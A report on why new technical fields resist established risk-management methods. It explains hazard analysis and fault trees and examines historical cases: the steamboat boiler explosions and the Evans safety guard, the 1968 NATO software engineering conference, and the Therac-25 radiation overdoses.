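# Why new technology fields resist established risk-management methods, from steamboats to AI

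## What established risk management consists of, and why a new field might refuse it

Risk management is the repeated work of identifying the ways a system could cause harm, estimating the risk, deciding how much is tolerable, applying controls and checking that they work. Engineers have done this in some form for over a century. In *Safety III*, a history and defence of the field, the MIT safety engineer Leveson (2020) finds the essence of this work in the American *Universal Safety Standards* of 1914, which required designers of machinery to define the hazards first and then find ways to eliminate them by design. Aviation, nuclear power, the chemical industry and defence have since built their own versions, with their own specialists and habits.

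Where these methods took hold, accidents fell. The US Navy used to lose a submarine every two or three years in peacetime. After the *Thresher* sank in 1963, the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme devoted solely to preventing flooding from which a submarine cannot recover. By 2020 the Navy had lost no submarine in the programme. Airline accident rates have dropped for about fifty years, while the number of flights has grown enormously. In the 1950s and 1960s, only a fifth of Americans were willing to fly. Leveson credits no single technique for the airlines' record, and new technology such as the jet engine also contributed.

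New industries often don't copy the safety methods of their neighbours. NASA confined its safety efforts to workplace injuries until 1967, when a fire at Cape Kennedy killed three Apollo astronauts. By then the Air Force had a full safety discipline for missiles, and many of the same firms worked for both. Steamboat engineers, programmers, molecular biologists and AI companies have also had safety methods available and have rejected them, adopted only a part or made their own. There are at least five plausible reasons for this, and weighing them requires knowing what the established methods were.

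### The cycle

Engineers use "hazard" to mean a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions. In Leveson's example, a chemical plant hurts people when it releases a toxic chemical and the wind carries it to where they are standing. The release is the hazard. The plant's designer can prevent it, but has no control over the wind or where people stand.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has condensed the whole cycle into general guidelines, ISO 31000. Under ISO's *Risk management* (2018), an organisation first sets the scope, the context and the criteria by which it will judge risks. It then identifies the risks, analyses them and evaluates them against its criteria. To treat the risks it will not accept, it selects controls and plans their introduction. After that it monitors, reviews, records and reports, and it consults the people concerned throughout.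 The guidelines suit organisations as different as a bank and a rocket maker. They are also undemanding in that no company can pass or fail them, because ISO does not allow their use for certification.

Most of the difficulty is in setting the criteria. The physicist Alvin Weinberg coined the word "trans-scientific" for questions that people can state in scientific terms but that science cannot answer, and "how safe is safe enough?" is one of them. Someone who profits from a system and someone who lives beside it may answer differently, and no calculation can settle who is right. A field that accepts the cycle therefore accepts, at least in principle, that people other than its own experts may have a say.

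### The methods

Hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm, made before the system goes into use. Its modern form grew out of the US Air Force's ballistic missile programmes of the 1950s. Until then the Air Force had relied on what engineers called fly-fix-fly, which meant investigating a crash, removing its cause and flying again. This approach proved disastrous with missiles. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within eighteen months of entering service, and the Air Force scrapped the weapon in less than two years, though it was meant to last at least ten. System safety, the discipline that came out of this experience, treats safety as a property of the whole system, including people and organisations, rather than of single parts. In 1966 the Department of Defense required it on all development contracts.

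System safety also ranks the ways of dealing with a hazard. Engineers eliminate it by design if they can. If they can't, they try to make it rarer, then to contain it, and only as a last resort to limit the damage with measures such as alarms and lifeboats. In the mid-1960s the chemical industry developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which analysts go through a plant item by item and work out the causes and consequences of each possible deviation from normal operation.

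An analyst using failure mode and effects analysis lists the ways each component can fail and traces what each failure would do to the system. Histories usually place the method's origin in US military procedures of the late 1940s. It is poorly suited to combinations of faults because, as *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) notes, it does not show how the various causes relate to one another.

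A fault tree runs in the opposite direction. The analyst puts one unwanted event at the top and works down to its immediate causes, then to theirs, joining causes with AND where all must occur and with OR where any one is enough. Bell Telephone Laboratories developed the technique in 1962 for the Air Force's Minuteman missile, according to ReliaSoft's *Fault Tree Analysis*, and Boeing later applied it extensively.

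A small example shows what such a tree is good for. Suppose a vessel in a chemical plant has two controls against excess pressure: an automatic cut-off that stops the inflow, and a relief valve that vents the gas. Each fails once in 1,000 demands, a demand being an occasion on which the pressure rises and the control has to act. The top event is that the pressure rises and neither control works. If the two fail independently, they sit under an AND, and the analyst multiplies:

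1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose that a technician sometimes sets both controls with the same faulty gauge, and that this disables both of them once in 10,000 demands. The tree needs an OR, because the vessel is unprotected if the controls fail separately or if the shared cause strikes. For events this rare the analyst can simply add:

1/1,000,000 + 1/10,000 ≈ 1/9,900

Joint failure is now about 100 times more likely, and nearly all of the risk comes from the gauge. A third control set with the same gauge would hardly help, because it would cut the chance of all three failing separately to one in a billion but leave the one in 10,000 chance that the gauge makes them fail together. Stamatelatos and colleagues work through a similar case with three components and find that a shared cause behind one per cent of failures makes the loss of all three 10,000 times more likely. The answer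 depends on the figure for the shared cause, which nobody has for a young technology.

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of an accident by combining the chances of the events that could lead to it, usually using many fault trees. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sponsored the first full-scale assessment, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The NRC's *Fault Tree Handbook* followed in 1981, after a review group had advised the agency to use fault trees more widely. The nuclear industry particularly needed numerical estimates because it had to convince regulators and a worried public that plants were safe, and it couldn't wait the many years it would take to measure such a low accident rate.

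Specialists disagree about how far to trust the results of probabilistic risk assessment. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that these assessments have repeatedly exposed weaknesses that some of the best engineers had missed. Leveson objects that they tend to assume random, independent failures and good management, and that the few experiments on their accuracy have not been encouraging. A newcomer who rejects the method therefore has some support among respected safety engineers.

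The remaining methods are about organisations more than machines. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It puts the burden of proof on the system's operator. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations in 1992, four years after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

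A safety management system is an organisation's standing arrangements for assigning responsibility for safety and for reporting, reviewing and correcting hazards. Leveson dates the emphasis on such systems to the mid-twentieth century, and cites the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, as proof that technical analysis is not enough without good management. Incident reporting collects near misses so that people can act on them before an accident happens. NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme for American aviation since 1976.

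### Five explanations

A new field may refuse established safety methods largely because they come from outside and offend its professional identity, the view its members share of what their work is, who counts as competent and who may judge it. An outside method can conflict with every part of that view. *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) describes how scientists attribute selected qualities to science so that others fall outside it, in order to expand their authority, shut out rivals or protect their autonomy.

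One of Gieryn's examples is the physicist John Tyndall, who advised the British government on lighthouses from 1866. Tyndall complained that the lighthouse engineers had closed their minds to innovation from outside. The government sided with the engineers, and he resigned in protest in 1882. In public lectures, he described science as practical and empirical when arguing against the Church, and as theoretical and pure when arguing against engineers. Each description served his purpose, but Gieryn refuses to call this bad faith because science really is all of those things.

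In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott treats professions mainly as competitors for jurisdiction, the accepted right to deal with a class of problems. Psychiatrists and social workers, for example, competed over the treatment of the mentally ill. *The professions as an object of study* (2008) explains that, for Abbott, abstract knowledge allows a profession to redefine a problem as its own and keep rivals out. On this account, programmers who recast an accident risk as a programming problem have taken jurisdiction over it from safety engineers.

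Identity is a good explanation for resistance when a field rejects a practice from outsiders and later accepts much the same practice, under a new name, from its own members. It is a poor explanation if the field invites the outsiders in or raises objections that specialists in the older method would accept.

A second explanation is that people believe a technology is so new that existing safety methods do not apply to it. This novelty claim is often sincere and can be partly right. Leveson accepts that when little is known about a technology, people can learn only by experiment, as early aviators did. But experimenters can use test pilots and wind tunnels instead of trying things out on the public.

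The claim that a technology is too new for an established method is more credible when the people making it name an assumption in the method that the technology breaks. If they cite only newness in general, then adopt the method some years later with the technology largely unchanged, their belief that the method didn't apply was probably the obstacle. If they began making the claim only when a regulator appeared, they probably had another reason for resisting.

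*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) gave the standard account of how competition affects safety. Rasmussen pictured people working within three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the firm, crossing the second makes the workload unbearable, and crossing the third causes an accident. Managers push for efficiency and workers look for the least effort, and both pressures move the work towards the limit of safe operation, even if nobody decides to take more risk. Layers of protection can hide this drift. Breaking one layer has no visible effect while the others hold, so the layers decay unnoticed.

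One of Rasmussen's cases is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different parts of the business had each saved time or money on loading, passenger numbers, schedules or docking, and none of them could see the combined effect.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that a related process, which she called the normalisation of deviance, took place at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986. Engineers and managers saw damage to the booster rockets' seals that the design did not allow for. After further flights ended without disaster, they came to treat the damage as acceptable.

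Rasmussen and Vaughan both wrote about organisations that already had safety methods and let them weaken. The claim that the same pressures keep a new field from adopting such methods is a further inference. Records of people postponing safety work to meet a deadline would support it, as would a field that adopted the methods once competition eased. Refusal by people under no time pressure would count against it.

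The Atlas missile programme only partly supports the idea that haste makes a field refuse risk management. The Air Force built Atlas in a great hurry because it feared nuclear war, and schedule pressure led managers to carry on despite warnings. But the losses then pushed the Air Force to adopt system safety, even though it was still in a hurry. Haste delays a method only as long as accidents seem cheaper than prevention, and they may not be. A large early study of American factories, in which the main engineering societies took part, found that production rose along with safety.

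A new field may fail to adopt established safety methods because it faces no outside compulsion, meaning pressure from law, liability, insurers or customers. Leveson's account of American labour history suggests how much the absence of that pressure matters. Injured workers in the nineteenth century could rarely win damages. The courts excused an employer if the worker had contributed to the accident, if a fellow worker had, or if the worker had known of the danger and taken the job anyway. Employers investigated most accidents themselves and mostly found the workers responsible. Companies began to organise prevention once state laws made them pay regardless of fault, starting with a 1911 Wisconsin law that the courts upheld.

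Between 1888 and 1894, some 16,000 railway workers died coupling cars by hand, while managers maintained that only more care would help. Automatic couplers had been shown to work about twenty years earlier. Congress required them in 1893, and within about three years the death rate had fallen by 35 per cent.

If compulsion explains adoption, a field should leave an available method unused for years, then adopt it soon after a law, a court ruling or an insurer's demand. Voluntary adoption before any such pressure would be evidence against this explanation, as would a strict rule that produced only paperwork. In a fast-moving field, compulsion may be weak simply because it comes late. According to Rasmussen, American regulators typically need six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules.

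Finally, the field may be right that the method does not fit. Leveson, a defender of safety engineering, made some of the best arguments for this. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson argued that digital technology had undermined several standard techniques, including redundancy. Two copies of a program contain the same errors, so in the fault tree above the shared cause would completely outweigh independent failures. Writing two different versions creates other problems. When NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, every software problem came from the extra code that managed the redundancy rather than from the simpler control software.

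The older techniques also look for parts that fail, so they can miss accidents caused by how parts interact. Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight and NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander because of how their components worked together, even though the components did what their designers had specified. There is also less time to learn how a new product fails. Early in the twentieth century a basic discovery took about thirty years to become a product, but by 2004 it took two or three.

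Leveson concluded that engineers needed new forms of hazard analysis, and did not suggest abandoning it. So whether established methods fit a new field has to be judged one method at a time. A field may have good reason to refuse to estimate the probability of an accident, but no good reason to refuse to look for hazards. The best evidence that a method doesn't fit is a trial in which capable people who want it to work apply it, see it fail and can identify which assumption did not hold. If the method works in the new field with modest changes, poor fit was not the main obstacle to adopting it.

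Several of these causes can operate at once and reinforce each other. For example, when one technique really doesn't fit the field, a profession that wants to keep out all the others can use that misfit as its best argument.

### Kinds of response, and the limits of the evidence

Resistance also takes different forms. The railway managers refused to fit a device that worked, while NASA adopted part of established risk management. Early in the Apollo programme, somebody calculated the chance of landing astronauts on the moon and bringing them home, and it was unacceptably low. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, this result put NASA off quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident, and the agency relied instead on failure mode and effects analysis and other qualitative methods.

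The chemical industry developed HAZOP for its own conditions. AI companies have done something similar with frontier safety frameworks, their published policies linking dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. A field's own method is a real substitute for established risk management if people use it to find hazards before release, decide in advance how much risk is tolerable, and check that the controls work. If they skip any of these steps, they have adopted only part of the established cycle.

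This report draws on eight cases for evidence of which explanation holds where. Five are from earlier technologies: steamboat boilers, early software, recombinant DNA, internet security and automated driving. Three are from AI: the field of AI safety research, the companies' frameworks, and OpenAI's practice in 2026. These cases are useful because each is documented well enough to establish what methods were on offer, what people said against them and what happened afterwards.

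Cases picked this way cannot show how often new fields resist. Disputes leave papers and disasters lead to inquiries, but an engineer who borrows a checklist from a neighbouring trade leaves almost no record. The sample therefore probably overstates open conflict, and it leans heavily on the United States. It can still show whether a law came before or after a change in practice, and a single clear counterexample can disprove the claim that any one cause always plays a part.

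## Steamboat boilers: engineers against a required safety device, 1824–1862

Steamboat boilers were the first machines that the United States government regulated for safety. *Blood and Steam* (White, 2019) recounts that the first steamboat went down the Mississippi in 1811, and that within twenty years every town on the river relied on steamboats for trade. But the boilers kept exploding. The economist David Denault counted 2,221 deaths from explosions over roughly the three decades to 1848, nearly four-fifths of them on the western rivers (the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries).

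Scientists in Philadelphia and officials in Washington wanted an automatic device that would give warning whatever the engineer did. Leading steamboat engineers wanted stronger boilers and better-qualified men to run them. The two sides fought for years over one such device, the Evans safety guard. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, reconstructed the dispute from more than 800 pages of Treasury Department records.

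### Why the boilers exploded

A western steamboat's boilers were long iron cylinders, set in a row and partly filled with water. Hot gas from the fire passed through each cylinder in pipes called flues, and the surrounding water kept the flues from overheating. Only about an inch of water covered the flues, compared with about 14 inches in a locomotive. If the water level dropped, the exposed iron could turn red hot, soften and give way.

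The water level in the boilers was most likely to drop when the boat stopped. The pumps that fed the boilers ran off the engine, so they stopped with it, but the crew kept the fire going to have steam ready for departure. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that explosions overwhelmingly happened at or near the dock. When passengers crowded to one side, the boat also tilted, and water drained out of the boilers on the high side.

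The iron was also weak. Boilermakers riveted together plates a quarter of an inch thick or less, and some suppliers stamped bad iron with false marks of quality. Some boilers visibly swelled and shrank as the engine's valves opened and closed. Working pressures rose from 50–125 pounds per square inch (psi) in the early boats to more than 200 psi by the mid-1850s. High pressure allowed engines light enough for a shallow boat and strong enough for a swift current. Engineers habitually disabled the safety valve, which was designed to release steam when the pressure got too high, because running short of power at a bad moment could wreck the boat on the rocks.

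Many of these men had little training. The trade grew so fast that some served apprenticeships of only three months, and owners replaced experienced men with cheaper ones. Thomas Haldeman, an engineer and steamboat captain, complained in 1830 that scarcely one engineer in twenty could do the calculation for a safety valve. Captains and passengers also liked to race. William Gouge, a senior Treasury official, later wrote that the general rule had been to prefer speed to safety.

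### The experiments and the two laws

In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed perhaps 60 people. That year the Treasury agreed to pay for boiler experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society founded in 1824 to promote the mechanical arts. Historians generally consider this the first federal research grant. Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania, directed the work. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes how his team watched water boil in a small glass boiler and burst other boilers in an abandoned quarry.

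Bache's team disproved several popular theories. It found that water did not break down inside a hot boiler and release explosive hydrogen, as some engineers believed. Pumping cold water into an overheated boiler lowered the pressure, and adding more lowered it further, whereas other engineers had thought the water would flash into steam and burst the boiler. The team also made a boiler explode in the quarry by raising the pressure slowly, which disproved the river men's belief that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion. Another group measured how heat weakened iron and copper. In its 1836 report, the Institute recommended regular inspections, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties for breaking the rules.

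Few people on the rivers learned of this, because the report appeared only in the Institute's own journal and in a printing of 500 copies. Most of Congress was not interested. In an 1840 report, the Senate Committee on Commerce recorded the usual case against regulation, which was that accidents cost owners money and endangered crews' lives, so neither group would neglect safety. William Redfield, an agent for a steamboat line, thought regulation would make owners feel less responsible.

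Congress passed a law only after another disaster. In April 1838 the *Moselle*, reputedly the fastest boat on the rivers, blew up near Cincinnati. White puts the death toll at 81, while Langlois and colleagues put it at 151. The House of Representatives, which had been holding up a Senate bill, acted after the explosion. White argues that the early steamboat laws came solely from fear of sudden, random death, and that Americans had not changed their minds about regulation in general.

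The act of 1838 required every boiler to be inspected twice a year but gave inspectors no criteria. Their only pay for the work was the five dollars that owners gave them for each inspection, so many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. The act also made an explosion evidence of negligence in court unless the owner could show otherwise. But few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

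In 1852 Congress replaced this system for passenger boats with a federal Steamboat Inspection Service, and the government now paid for inspections. Every year inspectors had to give each boiler a hydrostatic test, which meant filling it with water and pumping it up to one and a half times its working pressure. A weak boiler would leak or split, but without a violent release of steam. The act limited working pressure, to 110 psi according to Langlois and colleagues and 150 according to Bernhardt. It also required an adequate water supply, stamped iron plates and a safety valve locked against tampering, and it authorized inspectors to license engineers and pilots. Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* noted in 1853 that ferries, tugs and towing boats were exempt.

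### The Evans safety guard

Bache distrusted the ordinary safety valve because it responds only to pressure. When the water is low, a flue can be close to collapse while the pressure is still moderate, so the valve stays shut. A device that responds to heat can detect both this danger and excess pressure, because steam gets hotter as its pressure rises.

French law already required something of the kind on factory boilers. A plate of lead and tin alloy covered a hole in the boiler, and if the boiler overheated, the plate melted and let the steam out. This was a poor solution for a steamboat, which might then lose all its power in a strong current. Bache also found the plates unreliable. Steam pressure squeezed out the parts of the alloy that melted first, leaving a sandy mass that melted only at a higher temperature and could block the hole. He concluded that the alloy should be enclosed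 in a case that let in heat but kept out pressure.

Cadwallader Evans, whose father Oliver had developed the American high-pressure engine, had sketched such a device in 1832. In his design, solid alloy at the bottom of a closed tube held up a weighted stem. If the boiler overheated, the alloy melted and the stem dropped, opening a small valve that let steam escape loudly. The boat kept most of its steam, and the engineer could find the cause, reset the stem and let the alloy harden again. Evans later extended the tube down to the flue, the hottest part of the boiler, and by 1850 he had a version he considered finished.

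Evans meant the guard to be a check on the engineer as well as the boiler. In his 1834 patent, he put the mechanism in a locked iron case and gave the key to the captain. Bache had wanted passengers to see his earlier device, so that engineers could not hide their carelessness.

Evans began selling guards at the Pittsburgh wharves around 1840 for about 75 dollars each. Many engineers called them an "intolerable nuisance", and few owners bought one. The 1852 act, drawing on Bache's findings, required that fusible alloy be protected from steam pressure. Although the act did not name Evans's guard, the Treasury took this requirement as grounds for promoting it, and by 1855 had put it on hundreds of boats. Officials regarded the guard as protection against incompetent and negligent engineers.

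The engineers objected that the alloy was defective, that the guard stifled innovation and that it took away their control over their own machinery. The Treasury defended the device for years. It hired the chemist James Booth to study and produce the alloy, and officials tried to steal Evans's recipe because he kept it secret. They forbade engineers to interfere with the guards, and in 1859 they had one prosecuted in federal court as an example. By then the engineers were in open revolt, and St Louis was a major centre of opposition. The inspectors quietly gave up on the guard around the start of the Civil War.

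The engineers were right that the alloy became unreliable with repeated use. Enclosing it in a tube protected it from pressure, but it oxidised each time it melted, and a crust built up at the bottom of the tube. The stem could then no longer drop far enough to sound the alarm. Evans added a heavy weight to force the stem through the crust, but engineers were still disputing the alloy's reliability with him in the 1840s. The chemist J. Lawrence Smith also told an audience in New Orleans around 1851 that fusible plugs had not worked as well as people had expected, and the Treasury paid for expensive investigations of the alloy's weaknesses.

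But the engineers were also defending their status. They had disabled ordinary safety valves long before the guard appeared, so their tampering with the guard does not by itself show that it was faulty. Their complaint about losing control would have applied equally to a guard that worked perfectly. Some also resented the idea that they had anything to learn from books. Haldeman reported that on the day the *Knoxville* exploded at New Orleans in 1850, its engineer had turned down a pamphlet by Evans on the causes of explosions, saying he understood his business.

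The engineers did, however, support some forms of regulation. In the early 1840s, engineers in Cincinnati asked for a board of qualified engineers in each port to examine everyone who wanted to practise. In 1850 Congress invited western engineers to help overhaul the law, and after 1852 members of their associations became inspectors. Licensing improved their standing and kept out cheap competitors, whereas requiring the guard put skilled and unskilled men under equal suspicion. The engineers accepted compulsion when people like themselves administered it, as one would expect of a profession protecting its identity.

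Defects in the alloy probably did more than professional pride to end the use of the guard. The inspectors' verdict is weak evidence of this, because so many of them were engineers. Better evidence is that the U.S. Congress still required fusible metal on boiler flues in 1866, in *An Act further to provide for the Safety of the Lives*. The principle of a metal that melts as a warning was therefore still in use after Evans's mechanism was gone. Pride better explains why the quarrel was so bitter, and why engineers objected to the guard before most of them had used one.

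### Was the trade already becoming safer?

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power*, a 1966 article by the historian John G. Burke, is the standard account of these laws. Burke argues that the unregulated steamboat trade was failing, that the death toll and the efforts of scientifically informed citizens gradually weakened the belief that owners' self-interest would protect the public, and that federal regulation fixed the problem.

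Langlois and colleagues tested this by dividing explosions and deaths on the western rivers by the distance passengers and crew travelled. In the table below, the rates are averages of their yearly rates, and the totals come from multiplying those yearly rates by the miles travelled.

| Years | Explosions | Explosions per million person-miles | Deaths | Deaths per million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
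| 1825–29 | 17 | 0.044 | 88 | 0.24 |
| 1848–52 | 69 | 0.008 | 899 | 0.11 |
| 1853–57 | 29 | 0.002 | 232 | 0.02 |

More people than ever were dying in steamboat explosions around 1850, as newspaper readers believed, but travel had grown about fortyfold since 1825. The explosion rate had fallen by four-fifths before the 1852 act, and a traveller's risk of dying in an explosion over a given distance had more than halved. That risk was of the same order of magnitude as the risk of dying in a car for most of the twentieth century, though the car figures count vehicle-miles and the steamboat figures leave out fires and collisions.

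Much of the improvement came from ordinary changes in the trade. Boilermakers replaced cast iron with wrought iron in boiler ends, and glass gauges made the water level easier to see. The most important change may have been the "doctor", a pump with its own power supply that kept the boilers full while the boat was at the dock. Ownership also became more concentrated, which may have given owners more reason to train and supervise their crews.

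Even so, the explosion rate fell by about 70 per cent in the five years after 1852. Langlois and colleagues found that the 1838 act had no detectable effect and that the 1852 act had a large one. From the earlier trend, they estimated that there would have been about 130 explosions from 1853 to 1860 without the 1852 act, compared with the 47 that occurred. On that trend, the rate in 1860 would still have been higher than the actual rate in 1853.

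The statistics cannot fully separate the law's effect from that of other changes at about the same time. The doctor pump and the glass gauge came into wide use just before 1852, and some of their benefit may have appeared after the law passed. Denault's 1993 dissertation found no proof that the inspection service had reduced the rate of deaths and injuries, and gave more credit to federal research on the strength of boiler materials. A year later he was one of the three economists who found that the act had worked. After 1857 the explosion rate slowly rose again, and the death rate rose much more steeply, perhaps because larger and more crowded boats put more people near each explosion.

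The timing is some evidence that the law helped. The act took effect in the main river districts on 1 January 1853, and explosions fell from 16 in 1852 to 5 in 1853. The safety guard is an unlikely cause of the drop, since the Treasury was still working on the alloy in 1854. Langlois and colleagues give most of the credit to the hydrostatic test, which found weak boilers without requiring a theory of explosions or the cooperation of the engineer on duty.

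Burke was therefore right that regulation saved lives, but wrong to describe the steamboat trade before regulation as failing. This case supports the view that outside compulsion matters, but a law must also contain a test people can fail, since the 1838 act was compulsory and achieved almost nothing.

### Leveson's warning to software engineers

Leveson used this history as a warning in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992, republished in 1994 and reprinted in IEEE's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* in 2021). Engines had improved faster than boilers, Leveson argued, just as computer hardware was improving faster than the methods for writing software. Engineers had fitted safety valves and fusible plugs without understanding why boilers burst, and software engineers were likewise relying, even in aircraft, on techniques that nobody had properly tested. In both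 fields, people blamed operators for accidents that designers had made likely, and demand for skilled workers exceeded supply.

Leveson wanted to make computers in dangerous systems safer rather than keep them out. James Watt had campaigned against high-pressure steam and had only delayed its use. She preferred the example of Elihu Thomson, an electrical engineer who thought high-voltage current too dangerous as it stood and developed safety devices for it. For software, this meant keeping programs simple and adding complexity slowly. A Canadian utility had written the shutdown system for a nuclear plant in about 6,000 lines of code, few enough for engineers to check thoroughly. The system proposed for the British reactor Sizewell B had 100,000 lines and combined shutdown with ordinary control, although nuclear engineers had long insisted on keeping the two apart. Leveson also warned that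 if software engineers did not set minimum standards of competence themselves, the government would.

Her account of steamboats relied on Burke and needs the same correction. She wrote that explosions kept increasing despite the new safety devices, which is true of their number but not their rate. She also argued that safe high-pressure engines required a deeper scientific foundation, but most of the fall in the explosion rate came while few river men had read the Institute's findings. They knew from experience that low water was dangerous, which was reason enough to want a better pump. The safety guard, by contrast, came out of the country's leading research programme on boilers but failed in use.

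The parallel is stronger on training and inspection. The 1852 act introduced licences and compulsory boiler tests together, and the explosion rate then fell much faster than before. It is not possible to tell from the figures how much of this was due to the licences.

The western steamboat engine had also reached its basic form by the end of the 1830s, so boilermakers and crews could spend the next two decades correcting the faults of one design. Software engineers often lack that advantage. The steamboat trade learned from dozens of explosions, none of which killed more than a few hundred people. Leveson was writing about computers that control systems such as nuclear reactors, where even a few accidents could be disastrous. Industries that run such systems cannot safely rely on learning from accidents to bring their accident rate down.

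## Early software: from the 1968 NATO conference to the licensing dispute

In October 1968, the NATO Science Committee held a conference at Garmisch, in West Germany, on why large programs so often arrived late, cost too much and failed. More than fifty manufacturers, users and academics from eleven countries attended. Naur and Randell (1969) recorded in *Software Engineering* that the organisers had chosen the phrase "software engineering" as a provocation, since it implied that software makers needed the theory and practical discipline of established engineers and didn't yet have them. Randell (1996), in *The 1968/69 NATO Software Engineering Reports*, credited the phrase to Fritz Bauer, the German professor who chaired the meeting.

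### Craft, mathematics or engineering

Most of the participants accepted the criticism. Douglas McIlroy compared programmers dealing with hardware makers to crofters dealing with industrialists. Another speaker said that teams built systems the way the Wright brothers built aeroplanes, by pushing the whole thing off a cliff, letting it crash and starting again. The US Department of Defense had given up that approach for its weapons two years earlier, when it began to require system safety.

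The conference participants disagreed about what kind of work programming should become. Alan Perlis said software was mathematical in nature, and Bauer wanted systems built in levels that formed a mathematical structure. Peter Naur thought designers should learn from architects and civil engineers. The British software entrepreneur Alexander d'Agapeyeff complained that programming was still too much of an artistic endeavour. The answer affected who could judge a program. A mathematician would ask for a proof, an engineer for standards and tests, and a craftsman would trust the opinion of an experienced colleague.

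Several speakers blamed haste. Edward David said that companies combined research, development and production in the competitive rush to offer the latest techniques, and that novel software carried risks nobody could calculate. John Buxton pointed to economic pressure from users and rival manufacturers. When someone suggested that designers record their wrong decisions so that others could avoid them, McClure said that confession was good for the soul, but d'Agapeyeff added that it was bad for a designer's career.

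Safety got little attention at the conference. David and a colleague warned that a malfunction in an advanced system could be a matter of life and death, but its report has sections on reliability and none on safety. Not everyone saw a crisis. Buxton said that 99 per cent of computers worked tolerably well, and others agreed that the problems were in the largest systems.

Employers also had reasons to want a more regular profession. Ensmenger and Aspray's *Software as Labor Process* describes a severe shortage of programmers in the United States, which had about 100,000 in 1967 and needed at least 50,000 more. Some private schools admitted anyone aged 18 or older who had a high-school diploma and could pay the fee. Programmers commonly described their work as more art than science. Psychologists could not find a test that reliably identified good programmers, and a mathematics degree did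 not predict success. An early IBM study suggested that the best programmers were ten times as efficient as average ones, which encouraged companies to look for exceptional people.

In *The Computer Boys Take Over*, Ensmenger argues that programmers presented their work variously as art, science and engineering, much as Tyndall had adapted his account of science to his opponents. According to a 2013 review in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*, Ensmenger concludes that programmers never fully became a profession and had no established certification like that of doctors or lawyers.

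Mathematicians had the most ambitious alternative, which was to prove that a program meets its specification for every input. A test shows only that it works for the inputs somebody tried. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie wrote the history of this effort in *Mechanizing Proof*. *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education, reports that early attempts failed because the complexity grew exponentially, and that by the end of the 1960s proof was clearly not going to solve the software crisis. Even a perfect proof would not show that the specification was safe.

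The Garmisch conference is better evidence about researchers than about working programmers. Haigh (2010) argues in *Crisis, What Crisis* that software engineering had little immediate effect on business data processing, and that more congenial approaches largely replaced the mathematical programme that Edsger Dijkstra and others had brought there. Still, the participants had invited comparison with engineers and mostly conceded that they fell short. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that programmers simply refused outside methods to protect their identity.

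### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that could treat tumours with either electrons or X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state company whose main business was nuclear reactors, made the machine. Eleven clinics in the United States and Canada installed one. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and government files.

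The danger came from combining X-ray and electron treatment in one machine. To produce X-rays, the machine fired electrons at a target and passed the resulting beam through a filter that absorbed most of it. This took an electron current about 100 times as strong as electron treatment did. A turntable moved the right equipment into the path of the beam. If the strong current came on with the turntable in the wrong position, nothing would weaken the beam before it reached the patient.

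An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off when something was wrong. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks. Leveson and Turner noted that companies increasingly thought such hardware was not worth the expense, or trusted software more. One programmer wrote the Therac-25's software over several years, starting from code for an older machine, and left very little documentation.

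AECL carried out a hazard analysis in March 1983, using a fault tree, but excluded programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It also assumed that software does not wear out, which is true but irrelevant, since programming errors are present from the start. The only computer faults it counted were broken components and random disturbances from sources such as electromagnetic noise.

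The analysts nevertheless gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in 100 billion, and "Computer selects wrong mode" one in 250 million. They justified neither figure. The first event sat under an OR gate, so any realistic allowance for programming errors would have far exceeded the analysts' estimate. If the program had even a one in a million chance of selecting the wrong energy, the true probability was 100,000 times the one in the tree.

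AECL went on trusting the machine after patients got hurt:

| Date | Clinic | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | Told the clinic's physicist that the fault he suspected was impossible |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | Blamed a switch, and claimed that its changes made the machine at least 100,000 times safer |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Wrote that neither the machine nor an operator could have caused the injury |
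| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Said an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical problem |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Reproduced the fault once the clinic's physicist had explained how |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | Announced further changes the next month |

AECL's claim of a 100,000-fold improvement did particular harm. The Yakima clinic's physicist later wrote that the staff had ruled out an overdose partly because of that figure. Yet AECL had never managed to reproduce the switch failure it blamed for the Hamilton overdose, and Leveson and Turner think software probably caused that overdose too. AECL also told both Yakima and Tyler that it knew of no similar injuries, although it had investigated the one at Hamilton.

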